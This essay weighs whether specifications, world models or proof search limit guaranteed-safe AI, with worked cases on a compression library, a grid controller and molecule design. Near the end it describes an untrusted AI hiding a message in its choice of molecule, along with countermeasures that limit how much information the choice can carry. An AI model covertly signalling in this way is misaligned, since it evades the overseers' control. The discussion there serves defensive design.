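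Whether AI can write proofs more cheaply than a specialist depends mostly on how often it fails. If each attempt at a 100-line proof costs £1 in computing and one attempt in 50 succeeds, the proof costs £50 on average, or 50p a line. If only one in 1,000 succeeds, the proof costs £10 a line, and hiring a specialist would be cheaper.

ARIA's cybersecurity projects could provide better evidence of whether AI makes verification cheaper. At the rate Ammann quotes for seL4, a grant of £2.5m to £3.5m would pay for verifying about 5,700 to 8,000 lines of code, but that rate includes research that nobody has to repeat. At the rate the seL4 team expected for a second kernel, the same grant would pay for about 16,000 to 22,000 lines. A team would therefore have to verify well over 22,000 lines of similarly difficult code to show that AI had lowered the cost.

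None of these figures includes the cost of a world model of weather or customers, because seL4 didn't need one. For the energy store, the operator mainly needs time to collect months or years of readings. Recording several batteries at once would shorten the wait only if they were far enough apart to have different weather, and someone would still have to show that the results applied to the operator's battery.

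## Which component holds the others back?

The bottleneck is the component whose improvement would most extend what developers can guarantee if the others stayed the same. Suppose a company wants guarantees for 1,000 systems. It can write a correct specification for 90 per cent of them, build an adequate world model for 50 per cent, and find a proof for 20 per cent. If success at each task is independent of the others, the company can guarantee 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 90 systems. Perfect specifications would raise that to 100, perfect world models to 180 and perfect proof search to 450, so proof search is the bottleneck.

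Now suppose AI raises the success rate of proof search to 90 per cent, which gives the company 405 guarantees. World models become the new bottleneck, even though they are no worse than before. Perfecting them would double the total to 810, while perfecting either proof search or specifications would add only 45 guarantees.

Nobody knows these percentages for real systems, partly because it is hard to say which component caused a failure. If the records for the energy store are consistent with any chance of a gain between 0.5 and 0.7, every attempt at a proof will fail because there is too little data, even though proof search will seem to be at fault. Even when proof search is clearly at fault, the reason may be unclear. Galois, which sells formal verification, acknowledges in *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* that when an AI gets stuck, people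 don't know whether to blame its reasoning, its training or the workflow around it.

### Proof search

When people wrote proofs by hand, proof search was usually seen as the component that held the others back. Kleppmann (2025) gives the economic reason in *Prediction*: for most systems, bugs are expected to cost less than the proofs that would eliminate them. He adds that users bear much of the cost of bugs, so developers have even less reason to pay for proofs.

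AI has changed the writing of formal proofs most in mathematics. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one mathematician working with an AI agent formalised the Prime Number Theorem in three weeks, whereas the previous formalisation took dozens of people more than a year. According to Trail of Bits, Anthropic has since announced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. That is 65 times the length of the original seL4 proof, though an AI may use more lines than a specialist to prove the same thing.

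AI still lags at proving programs correct. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* finds a gap of 75 to 95 points between how often models released up to April 2026 pass tests and how often they deliver proofs. The paper may emphasize this gap because it argues for proof-based benchmarks, but the low Lean scores on the vericoding benchmark also suggest that proofs lag. De Moura says AI can't yet prove the correctness of a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000.

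So the old answer is still persuasive for large programs. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* relies on it to argue that if AI can automate proofs, security may no longer depend on racing to patch each new flaw.

### Specifications

People who think proofs are becoming easier to produce usually see specification as the bottleneck. Lahiri takes this view because a checker can reject bad proofs, but only the user can validate a specification. People also increasingly accept AI-written code without reading it, so the specification may become the only thing they check.

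Nora Ammann partly agrees. In SoTA Letters, she says that AI can speed up proof search, but that getting the specification and its underlying assumptions right "remains genuinely hard". Those assumptions include the world model, so her answer is broader than Lahiri's.

Kleppmann also expects the difficulty to move to specifications, but he counts this as progress because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification, then having the AI write a fast program and prove that it gives the same results. This should work well for sorting a list, but nobody has a program for giving harmless advice that is obviously correct, even a slow one.

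The shortcut also helps little with AI agents, which interpret vague requests and act through other software. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes their programming model as "only partially specified" and puts specifications first on its agenda for making agents reliable. Lahiri asks what a specification would mean for a machine-learning pipeline. He also notes that most programming changes existing code. A request such as "add caching" omits nearly everything that should stay the same.

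Language models seem to write better specifications as they become more capable. On a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, specifications written by language models caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool had missed, and GPT-4's specifications were better than GPT-3.5's. But capability can't replace the user's decision about what she wants, and sometimes it isn't clear whose decision it is. De Moura gives the examples of medical devices and voting systems, where a specification expresses values as well as logic.

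### World models

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the main difficulty is the world model. He says that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical things. Engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so by that estimate, perfect proofs about the software would leave about four-fifths of the risk.

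His hardest case is biology. He argues that scientists would have to simulate a new virus and a human body over several years to predict whether the virus would harm people. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 simulated minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require measurements to start from, and a map of a millionth of one human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

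Dickson doubts that human-level AI would solve this soon, because human experts have already spent millions of hours on such problems. He expects major help only from superintelligence, which would come too late. And even if someone proved a DNA synthesiser safe, a buyer would struggle to confirm that the machine on her bench matched the one described in the proof.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that a model has to be true but doesn't have to be exact. A model can correctly state that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting what it will be. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning it includes everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. It can also leave unknown starting conditions unspecified. For the machine on the bench, Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, and accepts that buyers would also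 need assurance that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

Martinez Suñe also points out, in a comment on Dickson's post, that a GS AI specification can allow a stated probability of harm. This corrects Dickson's claim that most proponents hope to guarantee failure rates of 0 per cent.

Dickson asks for too much when he calls for a simulation of the whole body. Limiting a battery's charge, for example, doesn't require a model of every atom in it. But Ammann doesn't show in her reply that a useful overapproximation exists for any particular problem, because a model that allows every outcome is sound but can't be used to prove anything. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on her post, called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible, and dismissed the agenda as vaporware. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the position paper was less than a year old and funded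 projects had barely begun.

In one of Ammann's examples, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but Ammann notes that a proof would need a certified limit on the simplification's error, which is still missing.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that GS AI only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. He would rather people asked directly what could go wrong and why. For the energy store, that would produce a list of dangers but not the probability that it runs empty. An explicit model therefore adds something when people know the rules, but his objection is much stronger when they don't.

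### Infrastructure, specialists and adoption

De Moura, Lean's chief architect, draws another conclusion from the zlib port. A general-purpose AI with no special training produced it, so he thinks the barrier is now "platform readiness" rather than AI capability. By platform readiness he means how much feedback the proof software gives an AI, how much it automates, and how much existing knowledge its library holds. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* points instead to the lack of connections between proofs. For example, researchers have produced dozens of incompatible formal definitions of the C language, so a proof in one framework rarely supports a proof in another.

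De Moura and Galois both have a stake in these answers, but the difficulty of joining proofs is real and resembles that of joining models of batteries and weather. It becomes the bottleneck only once people have separate proofs to join. The zlib port is already close to that point, because programs that use the library could build on its theorem, but no one has a proof about a grid controller that needs to be joined to another.

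Others emphasise the shortage of specialists. Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people in the world can write proofs of this kind. Congdon (2025), in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, cites this guess alongside a remark by Hillel Wayne, a proponent of the specification language TLA+, that one large school bus could probably hold all its experts. AI can already do much of the work of people who write proofs, but if specifications are the bottleneck, TLA+ experts will become more valuable.

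Kleppmann suspects that the limiting factor will soon be culture, because engineers have to realise that formal methods have become practical. Ammann likewise asks ARIA's applicants for a convincing plan to get each verified system into use. Funders have good reason to care about adoption, since it determines how many people a guarantee protects. But it isn't a bottleneck by the definition above, because it doesn't extend what developers can guarantee.

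### A compression library

For the zlib port, proof search is no longer the main obstacle. De Moura attributed the theorem's one-gigabyte limit to how the AI had built its proof, and by June 2026 Lean FRO was presenting a version that covers files up to any maximum size the user sets. The world model is small because it consists of a programming language and the computer that runs it.

The missing component is the specification. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes traces the crash that the fuzzing agent found to the code that reads ZIP archives. A 156-byte file could give the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory. The fuzzing found no memory errors in the application code. The agent's other bug was in the software that runs Lean programs, so strictly speaking it was an error in the world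 model.

The published compression standard also leaves some cases open. Nayuki found such cases while writing a decompressor from the standard alone, and describes them in *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard*. A specification has to define what the program should do in those cases.

More capable AI would probably supply most of what is missing. An AI that can find the crash can also propose the rule that would have prevented it, such as never reserving more memory than the real file could need. People would still have to choose a behaviour wherever the standard doesn't specify one, but few of those choices are hard.

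### A power-grid controller

Ammann considers electrical grids a good fit for GS AI, using much the same criteria that Dalrymple set in 2024 for early applications. Much of the specification is available because operators already keep voltage and frequency within numerical limits. Engineers also know the equations for generators and power lines.

Proof methods currently hold the other components back. The learner-verifier certificates for stochastic systems cover two state variables, while even a simple model of 100 generators has 200. A more accurate world model wouldn't help while the verifier can't handle the current one. A better proof method would immediately give guarantees relative to the models engineers already have.

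A trusted backup, as in Dalrymple's 2024 design, would reduce the work of verification. Ammann notes that the verifier would then have to look only about two steps ahead. But someone must still prove that the backup can keep the whole grid safe from that point on.

AI systems are improving quickly at mathematics, so they could plausibly find better certificates or ways to divide the grid. Data would then become the bottleneck. Suppose an unusually long cold and windless spell would defeat any controller, and none has occurred in 50 years of records. If the years are independent, the records show with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of such a spell is below about 6 per cent a year. That bound is nearly 600 times a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000. AI might get more out of climate models and records from elsewhere, but it can't supply the thousands of years of local records needed to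 verify that limit directly.

### An AI that proposes new molecules

Suppose an AI designs new proteins or viruses for medicine, and a laboratory wants a guarantee that none of them will cause serious harm. Better proof search would help little, because there is no adequate world model on which to base the proof.

Ammann suggests a way to avoid simulating the whole body. A virus has to enter a cell to infect it, so a model could pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and calculate whether the viral protein could help the virus enter. This requires simulating only a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect anyone. She accepts that this method is beyond current capabilities and would rule out some useful gene therapies.

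Even a low error rate could be a severe problem when the model has to check many pairs of proteins. Suppose a design codes for 10 proteins and human cells have 3,000 kinds of surface protein, which gives 30,000 pairs. If the model wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless pairs, and its errors are independent, it rejects about 95 per cent of harmless designs. If it also misses 1 dangerous pair in 100, a virus with only one way into cells will pass 1 time in 100. Making the model more cautious means it misses fewer dangerous pairs but rejects more harmless designs.

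Blocking entry would not make every molecule safe, either. A toxin can do harm without infecting anything, and Dickson points out that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence into human cells. More capable AI could predict how proteins bind far better than today's systems, but a guarantee needs a limit on how often those predictions are wrong. Much of the evidence for that limit would have to come from laboratories, and experiments on living cells take time no matter how capable the experimenter is.

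Steve Omohundro avoids the need for a biological model by having people decide which DNA is safe. In a comment on Ammann's post, he says he never proposed that a machine should do this. A biosafety board would draw up a list of allowed sequences, and a gatekeeper would stop the synthesiser from making anything else. The specification is then exact, and the remaining work is to prove that nobody can bypass the gatekeeper. However, if an AI proposes new molecules, the gatekeeper would reject each one until the board had approved it. The proof would guarantee only that the synthesiser makes allowed sequences, and the board would still have to judge whether those sequences are harmful.

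An untrusted AI could also hide a message in its choice of molecule. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. But many molecules may treat the same disease. If 1,000 of them meet the specification, the choice can convey about 10 bits. She therefore suggests, as an alternative to uniqueness, limiting how much information the choice can convey.

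### Facts and priorities

Part of the disagreement is about facts. Lahiri and Galois can measure how often AI proves existing programs correct and how often its specifications miss what users meant. Dickson and Ammann disagree about whether AI will help with world models before it becomes too dangerous for the help to matter. Ammann cites WorldCoder, an AI system that writes world models as programs, as a sign that AI is already gaining this ability. The evidence is modest, because a program that fits its data can still leave out a factor such as frost. Whether useful overapproximations exist is also a factual question. They may well exist for a grid but not for toxicity.

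The rest of the disagreement is about which applications to consider. Lahiri and de Moura write about software, where people made the rules, and find specifications or tools lacking. Dickson writes about viruses and misinformation and finds world models lacking. Each may be right about his own cases. Ammann's emphasis also changes with the application. In 2025 she was defending GS AI for grids and biology, so she wrote at length about world models. In her 2026 letter, which is about cybersecurity, she singled out specifications and assumptions.

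Hatfield-Dodds complains that proponents discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that GS AI is feasible, but current and near-future AI in general when arguing that it is important, though he concedes that different people often make the two arguments. Ammann does limit her claim. She doesn't think GS AI is promising for safe chatbots, and she hopes that many narrow applications will together provide broad protection. One sceptical commenter asked what share of economically valuable work such applications would cover if each needed its own formally verified solution.

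Readers disagree in the same way about software security. One commenter on Ammann's post welcomed it but said it wasn't really an AI safety agenda. Another replied that a state could steal a powerful model from a company with poor security, which would defeat any plan that relied on the company keeping control of it. Readers persuaded by the second commenter will count the compression library as progress on AI safety and fund work on specifications. But for someone who mainly fears engineered pandemics, the world model will still be the bottleneck, even if every compression library has a perfect specification.
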